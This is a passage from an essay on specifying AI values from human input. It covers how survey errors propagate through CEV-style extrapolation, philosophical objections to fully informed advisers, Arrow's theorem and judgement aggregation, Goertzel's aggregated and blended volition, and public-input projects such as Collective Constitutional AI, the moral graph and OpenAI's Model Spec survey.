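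The methods barely address the third condition, because neither involves asking Fred which of his feelings he wants to keep. An informed-preference estimate would give Fred more facts but leave his hatred of Steve unchanged, although he wishes he were free of it. A deliberative poll might weaken the hatred if Steve happened to be in Fred's discussion group, but it might also weaken a feeling that Fred was glad to have.

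A survey could ask respondents to rate how much they resent some group of people and how much they would like to resent them. A designer could then fit opinion to resentment, as Althaus fits it to knowledge. The fourth step would set each person's resentment to the level they said they wanted, instead of setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum. This would cover only faults that people recognise and are willing to admit to an interviewer. The designer would also have to estimate what a less resentful Fred thinks from the answers of people who already feel little resentment, and they may never have had his reasons for hating anyone.

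## How far the result depends on the starting point

A rough survey is good enough if extrapolation leads to the same result from most starting points, but if different starting points lead to different results, an error in the survey can change which one people get.

Yudkowsky wrote that different classes of satisfactory initial definitions "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", or may all converge to essentially the same endpoint. An attractor is a final state that many starting points lead to. He was writing about the definition of volition that programmers choose, which is part of the procedure, but differences in the data could also lead to different endpoints. He suggested that the AI could compare the possible endpoints and look for one that was obviously best. If several remained, each the best by its own standard, he would accept any of them that was a nice place to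 live, even though something as trivial as a bird chirping in the programmers' window might determine which one was reached.

### Two toy models

Let x be the weight that a specification gives to one value, say the protection of wilderness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let x′ be its weight after one round of extrapolation. The two models below are only illustrations, and nobody knows whether extrapolating real people would resemble either of them. In the first,

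x′ = 0.25 + 0.5x

and each round halves the distance between any two starting points. In the second,

x′ = x + x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

and 0.5 is a tipping point. A weight above it rises every round, and a weight below it falls.

| Round | First model, from 0.2 | First model, from 0.8 | Second model, from 0.48 | Second model, from 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.470 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
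| 5 | 0.491 | 0.509 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

In the first model, two very different starting points lead to values less than 0.02 apart after five rounds, whereas in the second, two nearly identical starting points lead to final values of 0 and 1.

Suppose a designer sets x to the share of poll respondents who would protect wilderness even if it made housing more expensive. A random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. In the first model, five rounds reduce an error of that size to about a tenth of a point. In the second, it can reverse the outcome. If the true share is 52%, the poll has roughly a one in ten chance of coming out below 50%, which would give wilderness no weight instead of full weight. If the true share is 70%, a poll of this size will almost certainly come out above 50%.

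Polling 10,000 people would nearly remove the risk at 52%, but it would not remove errors caused by the wording of the question. In Rugg's experiment, a majority would "not allow" speeches against democracy, but only a minority would "forbid" them. However many people the pollster asks, the second model produces unanimous support for a ban from the first wording and no support from the second.

The second formula also describes a large population in which everyone repeatedly asks three random people and adopts the majority's opinion. If 52% hold an opinion at the start, almost everyone holds it after ten rounds. The like-minded groups in the Colorado experiment behaved a little like this, but the mixed groups in deliberative polls did not. So whether people who "grow up together" in an extrapolation come to agree may depend on whom they talk to.

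### What decides the endpoint

In the first model, a bad survey does little harm because the survey has little influence. Every start ends at 0.5 because of the numbers someone chose for the formula. With 0.35 in place of 0.25, every start would end at 0.7. Convergence keeps errors in the survey from mattering, and complete convergence would make the survey unnecessary, but the result may still be wrong. For example, Yudkowsky's procedure that interprets the leaves of a potted plant would converge perfectly if it gave the same answer for every Fred.

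*Anchored Sequential Deliberation* provides a more realistic case. In this 2026 paper, a group's decision is a point on a line. Each round draws two people at random, each with a favourite point, and their favourites influence the next decision. Anchoring ties each new decision partly to the last one. To find out how much the first decision matters, the paper compares two runs that start from different points but draw the same people. With λ as the strength of the anchoring, the distance between the runs changes as follows:

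new gap = λ × old gap + (1 − λ) × overlap

The overlap is the part of the gap that lies between the two people's favourite points. Suppose the runs are at 0.2 and 0.8, the favourites are 0.4 and 0.9, and λ is 0.5. The overlap then has length 0.4, and the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5. The gap can never grow, because the overlap is never longer than the gap. Stronger anchoring keeps later decisions closer to a central point but slows convergence.

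The first decision loses its influence, but people's favourite points still determine the central point, which is the population's median if opinions are spread symmetrically. If the favourites came from a biased survey, every run would gather around the wrong median, and comparing the runs would not reveal the error because they would agree. A designer therefore has to know which survey answers the later steps can revise and which they leave fixed.

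### The argument from the size of extrapolation

The student in the LessWrong exchange thought it a bit futile to ask everybody. To reach that conclusion, the student's argument needs three premises:

1. Two people from different cultures differ less from each other than either does from their own extrapolated self.
2. If so, extrapolation leads to much the same place whichever of them it starts from.
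3. Asking people has no purpose except to find that place.

The student stated only the first premise, as a guess. Whether it is true depends partly on how one measures distance. Two neighbours might agree about everything except whether God exists, and one could count that as a small difference or an enormous one. The commenter who proposed the interviews rejected the third premise because asking people also matters for consent.

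The second premise is the weakest, because it can fail even when the first is true. In the second toy model, people who start at 0.48 and 0.52 each move by 0.48, twelve times the initial gap between them, but still end up at opposite extremes.

The starting point can also matter when people neither converge nor diverge. Suppose that extrapolation raises everyone's weight on wilderness by 0.7. Someone at 0.10 moves to 0.80, and someone at 0.15 moves to 0.85. Both weights change a lot, but they still differ by 0.05, and calculating either person's final weight requires knowing their initial one.

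The argument would work if no tipping point lay between the people concerned. In the second model, for example, people at 0.7 and 0.8 both end at 1, so a designer would only need to know that they were above 0.5. Human beings may be alike enough for this to be true of most important values, but the size of the change is not evidence that they are. If the student's guess is right, that is a reason to think a poll of present opinion would make a poor final answer.

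Confidence that others will come to agree is also weak evidence. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He thinks they might agree to extrapolate all of humanity, because they would expect everyone to accept Islam in the end. He would rather they didn't find out beforehand that everyone ends up an atheist. At most one of these predictions can be right, and both would be wrong if extrapolation left believers and atheists with different views. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that a single grand theory of morality existed to be found.

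### Repairing beliefs one at a time

Even a perfect record of someone's opinions may not determine where extrapolation takes them. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) describes experiments with PLN, a program for probabilistic reasoning. He started with contradictory beliefs and had the program replace them one at a time, each with a belief that fitted the others better. Sometimes the final set was very different from the original, even though a consistent set existed fairly close to the original. Goertzel gives no figures and acknowledges that CEV would not work exactly this way, but the procedure resembles the mutual adjustment in reflective equilibrium.

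Suppose someone believes that people must never break a promise, but also that they should break one in each of six particular emergencies. A procedure that starts by bringing the six judgements about emergencies into line with the rule removes one conflict at each step and ends after changing six beliefs. A procedure that starts by changing the rule has to change only that one belief. A survey could record all seven beliefs correctly without showing which procedure to use.

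A rule of always making the fewest changes would determine which judgements to revise, but the results would sometimes be bad. Someone in 1800 might have believed that all people are equal while approving of six practices that treated slaves as property. The smallest change that made these views consistent would have been to give up the belief in equality. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies Rawls's method to language models, calls for developers to vet and modify skewed initial judgements. It also treats any equilibrium as open to revision in light of new information or experience.

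Goertzel adds that Fred has many possible futures, depending on what happens to him and on possibly chaotic processes in his own mind. One could average them in several ways. Suppose Fred decides to marry Susie. Of 100 possible future Freds, 60 are mildly glad of it (+1 each) and 40 bitterly regret it (−3 each). Most of the Freds favour the marriage, but the average score is −0.6. Under Yudkowsky's conditions this disagreement would count as spread, and the AI would leave the decision open, though the AI would still need a rule for how much spread is too much.

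### Objections to fully informed selves

Philosophers met similar problems in theories of what is good for a person. On a full-information account, something is good for you if you would want it for yourself after fully understanding every life open to you, including what each would be like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable because people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

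If that is right, the order of learning can change the result. Suppose Fred's informed self lives as a monk and then as a gambler. He may find casinos shabby after the monastery, but if he had gambled first, he might have found the monastery dull. He would have the same two experiences either way, but he could give opposite advice.

To remove the effect of order, the informed self could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, because the person sees it from an outlook shaped by all the others. The process might also drive the informed self mad, or he might compare Fred's limited existence with his own and conclude that Fred would be better off dead. His outlook would also keep changing, so there would be a different informed Fred for each moment, with no obvious way to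 choose between them.

Connie Rosati raised two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that people may have no reason to care what their informed selves advise. Someone who bluntly tells friends their faults may lack the empathy to feel how much the bluntness hurts. An informed self would need that empathy, and would then care about things the real person doesn't. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants them to.

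Rosati also objects that there may be no coherent self to consult. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity produce different sorts of people. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality, and so no basis for preferring either.

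Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only when the adviser knows everything, so they would not apply to an account based on all that the person is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers another of Rosati's complaints, that these accounts identify people with their current motives and so can't guide them in choosing what kind of person to become. He counts people's ideals among their motives. Fred wants to be rid of his hatred, so he already has a reason to listen to a version of himself who no longer feels it.

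Other replies lower the standard the adviser has to meet. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer gwern argues that Sobel's case works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. If occasional mistakes are acceptable, the adviser doesn't have to live every life. The post also cites Anton Tupa, who doubts that judging a life requires knowing what it feels like. One commenter on the post would accept some disagreement between informed versions of a person. When they recommend different lives, perhaps neither life is better, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

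Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 offer a reply that applies only to CEV. The philosophers were trying to define what is good for a person, so their accounts had to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV only has to estimate what is good for a person well enough to produce a nice place to live. But there has to be something for it to estimate. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted by another commenter under gwern's post, compares idealising a person to putting a fresh battery in a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If what is good for Fred is likewise independent of his informed opinion, then when two informed versions of Fred disagree, at least one is wrong, as with two watches that show different times. But if his informed opinion is what makes something good for him, nothing else can show which version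 to believe.

These replies give more support to the possibility of an informed adviser than to the claim that the order of learning doesn't matter. An adviser with limited information avoids Rosati's objection but can still be swayed by whichever arguments came first. Real people have this fault too, including the professional philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

### Running the extrapolation more than once

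Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest following many paths instead of one. In their model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI simulates many versions of a single person, extrapolated from different moments and along different lines of development. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they settle disagreements by voting on choices and making trades. No version has to live every life or suffer amnesia.

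Someone still has to choose the members. Muehlhauser and his co-author warn that if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random might leave the vote to insane members. Even if the members are sane, the result could depend on how the designer picked them. If 70% of the simulated Freds lived as monks first and came to prefer the monastery, the monastery would probably win the vote. A designer who started more of them in the casino might get the opposite result from the same Fred.

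Repeated runs could also provide a standard for deciding whether a survey is accurate enough, which the LessWrong thread lacked. A designer could extrapolate from a range of starting points consistent with the survey, including the answers to different wordings of each question, and vary the order of learning. If every run reached the same result on a question, more accurate polling would be unlikely to change it. If the results differed, the designer would know where to ask more people or better questions.

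Applying Yudkowsky's rule that an attempt at CEV should fail "visibly and safely" when volition is too chaotic would require comparing runs from different starting points, because a single run might not show that anything was wrong. In the second toy model, a run starting at 0.52 rises to 1 with no sign of chaos, and only another run from 0.48 shows how easily the outcome could have been different.

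The comparison could come out differently for different values. Arbital suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips but might still disagree about the best pizza toppings. A very rough survey would probably be good enough for the paperclip question. But agreement between people doesn't guarantee agreement between runs. In the second model, a poll error of a few points could reverse a nearly unanimous result.

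Nobody can yet run such a test on CEV itself. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, a 2024 paper on keeping an AI's goals stable as it rewrites itself, notes that neither CEV nor reflective equilibrium is very precisely defined. As a modest substitute, the organisers of a deliberative poll could give half of the small groups the briefing in one order and half in the reverse order, then compare their final answers. If the order of a weekend's reading moved opinion by several points, a designer would have good reason to expect larger effects from years of simulated learning.

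## From many people's answers to one specification

Fred and Ms. A each have one set of opinions to extrapolate. A survey of a thousand people gives a designer a thousand sets, many of which conflict. An AI that acts for everyone needs a single specification, or at least a rule for what to do when people disagree. Someone has to decide whom to ask, how much each answer counts and how to combine the answers. The designer can't settle these questions with another survey, because combining its answers would also require a rule.

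### Whom to ask

Developers who train language models on human feedback often use raters who are easy to recruit, and some groups are far more common among those raters than in the population. A designer can correct for this by choosing a balanced panel, or by keeping everyone and giving more weight to under-represented groups. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried both on PRISM, the survey of online workers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. PRISM also records how respondents rated various language models' replies.

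Researchers drew a panel of 145 raters using the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. The panel had to match the adult population of the United States, to within a tenth, on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained one version of a model on the panel's preferences alone and another on the preferences of every rater, weighted by the chance that the lottery would have picked that person.

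Suppose a pool contains eight graduates and two non-graduates, and every panel of four must have two of each. Each graduate has a one in four chance of a place, while both non-graduates are certain of one. If these chances are used as weights for the whole pool, a non-graduate counts four times as much as a graduate, and each group has a total weight of 2. Averaged over all possible panels, choosing a panel gives the same result as weighting everyone. Both methods use two people to represent half the population, so if one of them is unusual, the correction magnifies the error.

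Sana and colleagues compared the resulting models by how well they fitted a list of 75 principles that an earlier project had gathered from a representative sample of Americans. The model trained on the panel came first under all six ranking methods, and the weighted version beat a model trained on all the raters equally. The differences were greater for larger models. This is good evidence that the choice of raters affects how a model behaves. But they drew only one panel, so its lead over the weighted version may be partly due to chance. The panel also included raters from several countries, since the lottery matched people to American statistics without requiring them to live in America.

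A designer who selects a panel by lottery must still decide which population it should match. A panel of American adults leaves out children and most of humanity, and a worldwide panel would give Americans only about one place in 25.

### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Most polls count a mild preference and a passionate one equally. Yudkowsky thought that CEV should not, and that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a muddled preference of 60%. If preferences are weighted only by strength, and the other 30% don't care, the minority wins when its members care more than six times as strongly as the majority. If the designer also halves the weight of the majority's preference because it is muddled, the threshold drops to three times. Yudkowsky gave no formula, so the designer would have to choose the size of that discount.

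The strength of people's preferences is hard to compare. OpenAI had about 1,000 people rate possible features of an AI's reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), with numbers further from 0 for features they cared about more. If 60 people rate a feature at 1, 10 rate it at −8 and 30 at 0, the average is −0.2, so the 10 who dislike it outweigh the 60 who like it. But one person's 8 may not mean the same as another's, because some people use the ends of a scale more freely than others. A designer could give everyone the same number of points to divide among the features, but that assumes that everyone cares equally in total.

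People also have a reason to exaggerate if the result will affect them. If everyone with an opinion answered 10 or −10, the majority of 60 would win again, and the ratings would contain no more information than a yes-or-no vote. Muddle may be easier to measure than strength, because a survey can ask the same question in two ways. For example, someone who would "not allow" speeches against democracy but would also not "forbid" them is at least a little muddled.

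To score replies, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, multiplied each feature's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A feature that sixteen people rated at an average of 5 therefore contributes 5 × 2 = 10. Participants could also suggest features, which nobody else rated, and a suggestion that its proposer rated at 10 would contribute the same amount, 10 × 1 = 10. Extra raters therefore increase a feature's influence, but much less than proportionally. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of combining the ratings may be better.

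### Arrow's theorem

If strengths can't be compared, a designer might use only the order in which each person ranks the options. Suppose three people rank three values that an AI could put first:

- Ana puts liberty first, then safety, then equality.
- Ben puts safety first, then equality, then liberty.
- Cara puts equality first, then liberty, then safety.

Two of the three people put liberty above safety, two put safety above equality, and two put equality above liberty. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

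In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other rules run into trouble as well. With at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule based on rankings alone can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group does too.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on what they think of some third option.
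- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences the group always follows.

Breaking the condition about third options has practical consequences. In the Borda count, each person gives 2 points to their first choice out of three, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C on the list, A would have beaten B by three votes to two. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result by adding an option that nobody puts first. Averaging each option's position across people's rankings is equivalent to the Borda count, and Hitzig and colleagues did this to combine a crowd's rankings of an AI's replies.

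Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out coherent group preferences, though people sometimes read it that way. Majority voting works well with two options. It also works with more if they lie along a line, such as from low to high taxes, and everyone prefers options nearer their own favourite. The theorem doesn't cover rules that compare how strongly different people prefer the options. Such rules need a common scale, because the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each person scores on a private one. Drawing one person at random and adopting their ranking (random dictatorship) also avoids circular group preferences, and no single person always decides.

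CEV might avoid the theorem by not requiring a complete ranking. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's wishes cohere and to leave other matters open. A rule that ranks x above y only when everyone does will never produce a cycle, but it gives no ranking on most disputed questions.

The theorem doesn't show that the choice of rule will matter in a particular case, either. Sana and colleagues used six ranking methods, including the Borda count, and all six put the same model first. A designer can try several rules on the same answers and look more closely at the questions where the results differ.

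### Combining opinions before or after drawing consequences

Another difficulty can arise even when people can answer only yes or no. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are considering a policy, and each would adopt it only if she or he thinks both that it is safe and that safe policies should be adopted.

| | The policy is safe | Safe policies should be adopted | Adopt this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
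| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's opinions are logically consistent. But the AI adopts the policy if a designer combines their opinions on the first two claims and then draws the conclusion, and rejects it if the designer combines the conclusions that each person draws. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule which treats all people and all claims alike can avoid this problem in every case.

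Extrapolation also draws consequences from what people believe, so it matters whether it comes before or after the combining. Let R be the extrapolation, as before, and let C be the rule for combining opinions. With Sₐ, S_b and S_c as the three people's starting points, the choice is between

R(C(Sₐ, S_b, S_c)) and C(R(Sₐ), R(S_b), R(S_c))

and the two need not be equal. A designer who turns a survey into one average specification and then extrapolates it has chosen the version on the left. Informed-preference estimates follow the one on the right, since they adjust each respondent's opinion and only then take the average.

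Extrapolation can sometimes remove the conflict. Ben disagrees about a fact, so if the policy is safe, a Ben who knew more would accept it. Two of the three would then favour adoption, and both procedures would lead to it. Cara disagrees about what should follow if the policy is safe, and more facts might not change her mind. A group with several members like Cara, each rejecting a different moral premise, could still get opposite results from the two procedures even if everyone knew all the relevant facts.

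Extrapolating each person's views before combining them respects their own conclusions, but a list of conclusions is little help with new cases. Suppose a second policy comes up that everyone agrees is safe, so Ana and Ben would want to adopt it. An AI that knew their reasons could work this out, but not one that had learned only that the group rejected the first policy.

Survey designers should therefore keep each respondent's answers together. Published tables usually give only totals. A table might show that two thirds of people think the policy is safe and that two thirds would adopt safe policies. The share who accept both claims could be anything from one third to two thirds, so we can't tell from the totals whether a majority would adopt the policy.

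### Coherent Aggregated Volition

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel proposes to combine people's present opinions and skip most of the extrapolation. He calls a set of a person's goals and beliefs a "gobs", short for goal and belief set. He groups them because a goal often makes sense only given certain beliefs. For example, someone who wants to please God will pursue different things depending on what they believe God wants. A gobs may contradict itself, and a person may hold several of them to different degrees.

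The method also needs a distance between sets, so that it can measure how far a proposed set is from what each person thinks. Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) is then the search for a single set that does well on four criteria:

1. It is logically consistent.
2. It is compact, so that a short description is enough to state it.
3. It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
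4. The evidence supports the beliefs in it.

The policy example shows how these criteria interact. The distance between two sets is the number of claims on which they differ, and each candidate's total is the sum of its distances to Ana's, Ben's and Cara's sets. The last two columns give the totals if a disagreement about adopting the policy counts as two claims or as half a claim.

| Candidate set | Consistent? | All claims count equally | Adoption counts double | Adoption counts half |
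|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's three answers | No | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Ana's answers | Yes | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben's answers | Yes | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Cara's answers | Yes | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| No to all three | Yes | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |

The majority's answers are always the closest, but they are inconsistent. Three of the consistent sets tie for closest if all claims count equally. If the adoption claim counts double, the policy is rejected, and if it counts half, the policy is adopted. Strong evidence that the policy is safe would count against Ben's set under the fourth criterion but would not help choose between Ana's and Cara's.

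The weight of each claim is one of many free parameters, settings the proposal leaves for someone to choose. Goertzel lists others, including how to measure compactness and evidence, which logic to test consistency with, how to trade the four criteria against each other and which search method to use. Another is the kind of average. Suppose two people give the protection of wilderness a weight of 0 and a third gives it 1. The weight with the smallest average distance from all three is 0. If the designer squares the distances before averaging, the best weight is 1/3, and with very high powers it approaches 1/2. Higher powers give more protection to people who are far from everyone else.

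Goertzel regards these settings as an advantage. CAV is meant to produce a family of specifications, and groups could argue openly for different settings. He suspects that CEV would have just as many settings if anyone described it as precisely, and that one of them could determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. He also expects people to disagree less about how to measure distance than about goals and beliefs, so the designer could look for a measure close to the ones people already use. That may be true in general, but people would probably argue about a setting too if they saw that it would determine the policy they cared about.

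### Reasons for summarising present views

One of Goertzel's objections to extrapolating people is that they would resent it. Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve seems convincing because hardly anyone would defend the murder, so Goertzel retells it as a story about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie and says this is because she is clever and attractive. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that without this attraction he would be disgusted by the marriage. Few people would accept a machine's decision that they didn't really want to marry the person they had chosen.

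He also doubts the predictions, because someone who has built a life around a false belief might react to the truth in many ways, depending partly on how the people around them react. CAV therefore favours beliefs with good evidence but doesn't always let them override people's attitudes.

His other main objection would apply even if the predictions were perfect. He argues that part of being human is growing past one's own illusions. If an AI works out that Fred doesn't love Susie in the right way and arranges the world accordingly, Fred loses the chance to find out for himself. A system based on CAV would begin with a summary of humanity as it is and would change as people change. Goertzel also thinks CAV is simple enough to try on a small scale with existing software, using artificial agents with explicit goals and beliefs.

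The drawback, as Goertzel admits, is that the result keeps more of people's faults. Fred's volition, in the ordinary sense of the word that Goertzel prefers, is to kill Steve. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) discuss a similar case in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, in which Bob Jones often wants to kill all Martians but deeply hopes to be a nonviolent person. CEV would discount the desire because of this hope, while CAV would drop it because presumably few other people share it and because it doesn't fit a compact and consistent account of human values. CAV would protect Martians much less if most people hated them, although the evidence criterion might remove hatreds that depend on false beliefs.

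Survey errors matter more for CAV than for CEV for the same reason. A poll taken in a week when people were angry would put that anger into the specification, and later steps would do little to remove it. Goertzel suggests using only the goals and beliefs people show in a reflective frame of mind, or teaching people to reflect before collecting their views. Both would help, but they would also bring back some of the extrapolation he wanted to avoid.

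### Blending

Readers took "aggregated" to mean averaged, so Goertzel and Pitt renamed the idea Coherent Blended Volition. They borrowed the notion of a conceptual blend from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who study how people combine existing ideas into new ones. A blend combines the most essential elements of different views into a compact and harmonious whole.

Suppose half a town wants a road through a forest and the other half wants to keep the forest intact. Averaging their wishes might produce half a road, which would be no use to anyone. If the first group mainly wants to reach the hospital quickly and the second mainly wants quiet for the birds, the town could build a clinic on its own side of the forest. A poll on the road would not reveal this option, but interviews about people's reasons might.

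Goertzel and Pitt add that for the blend to be broadly acceptable, the different parties must agree, to some extent, that it includes enough of what is essential in their own views. A survey alone can't meet this condition, because nobody can approve a blend before it exists. The designer has to go back and ask, much as in the third step of the interviewing plan on LessWrong. Some parties may refuse every blend, as could happen if Cara thinks it essential that the policy not go ahead and Ana thinks it essential that it does.

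### Collective Constitutional AI

AI developers have already tried turning public answers into instructions for language models. These projects deal with how a chatbot should behave, a far smaller subject than humanity's extrapolated volition, but their organisers had to make the same choices.

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles called a constitution, have a model judge possible replies against it, and train on those judgements. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given poor data in trials.

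Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training could not satisfy, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements. They sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other.

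Suppose the groups make up 65% and 35% of participants. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 76% of participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If 75% of each group agree with a statement, it has slightly less support overall but a score of 0.56. Multiplying therefore favours statements that both groups support.

Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the top statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, though a fairly demanding one, since a statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it. But this protects only the groups the sorting finds. Deaf people, for instance, make up a small share of the population and were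 probably spread across both groups, so hearing people could have outvoted them in each.

After two researchers split the statements into ideas, three merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the AI accessible, including to people with disabilities.

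The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics tests. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that measures how far a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks information. It also matched the opinions of American political groups less well than the other model, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may not want an AI to share their opinions, so a model that reproduces poll results is not necessarily doing what the public wants.

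Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested whether such models follow each principle. Huang and colleagues also chose each principle separately and left the model to decide what to do when two conflict. The majorities in the three-person example contradicted each other because they too were decided separately. The public's answers were close to a final specification for the experimental model. The researchers edited the answers but had no later stage in which to correct what people had said.

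### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that Collective Constitutional AI collected miscellaneous comments, such as that the AI should be fun or should always do the right thing, and called them values. They define a value as something a person uses to make choices and cares about for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately expresses a value, while needing one that is open does not.

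They tried their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive questions. One came from an imaginary Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks an AI what to do. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in answering her and wrote the result on a "values card". One card recommended helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience, and another recommended encouraging her to make her own choice without pushing any other agenda.

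Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in that situation. The results form a moral graph, a network whose arrows point from one value to another that people considered wiser. Values from people with relevant experience, including women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not told anyone whom to treat as an expert. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others did not judge their value wisest.

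Asking which value is wiser gets people to do some of the extrapolation themselves. They compare their first answers with ones they may not have thought of, and the graph records which they judge wiser. They can extrapolate only a little this way, because they have to recognise the wiser value on reading the card. The arrows can also form a cycle, for the same reason majority votes can, and a designer would then need another rule to break it. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to later work, so the high approval was for a description of values, not for anything an AI did with it. They expect wiser values to emerge as more people take part, which would make any particular graph provisional.

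### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The ratings from −10 to 10 come from a survey OpenAI ran to find out how far the public agreed with it. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained their choices.

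OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had also trained the model on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

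OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked these against people's written reasons. Company staff then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. They were least likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority in the document.

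The public's answers were therefore advice, and the company made the final decision. It had some reason to, because participants compared replies to one request at a time, and a person may see no harm in one persuasive political message without considering what happens if the same system writes millions. OpenAI weighed such risks in its review. But it didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as an evolving document and public input as one of several ways to improve it.

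Hitzig and colleagues used the same survey to study why people disagreed. They made two versions of the data from about 15,000 usable criteria for replies to 986 requests. The full version kept the contradictions, and the core version had up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. They tested both on new replies with 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original survey. A given person preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs of replies.

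The core version did as well as the full one, but the test measured agreement with typical participants and the crowd as a whole, so it couldn't have detected much of a loss from dropping minority opinions. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample, and they don't propose either version as a specification for a model.

Others doubt that such projects have had much influence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a review of research, finds that major developers have clearly explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. It also describes problems in earlier experiments OpenAI funded: public opinion shifted frequently, participant selection was biased, and opinions on polarising issues were hard to combine. The changes OpenAI adopted after its own survey show some influence, though only within limits the company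 set.

### Principles from people's reasons

Many different principles could explain why someone prefers one reply to another. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" A rater preferred the longer of two polite replies, explaining that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, one might infer that people like detail.

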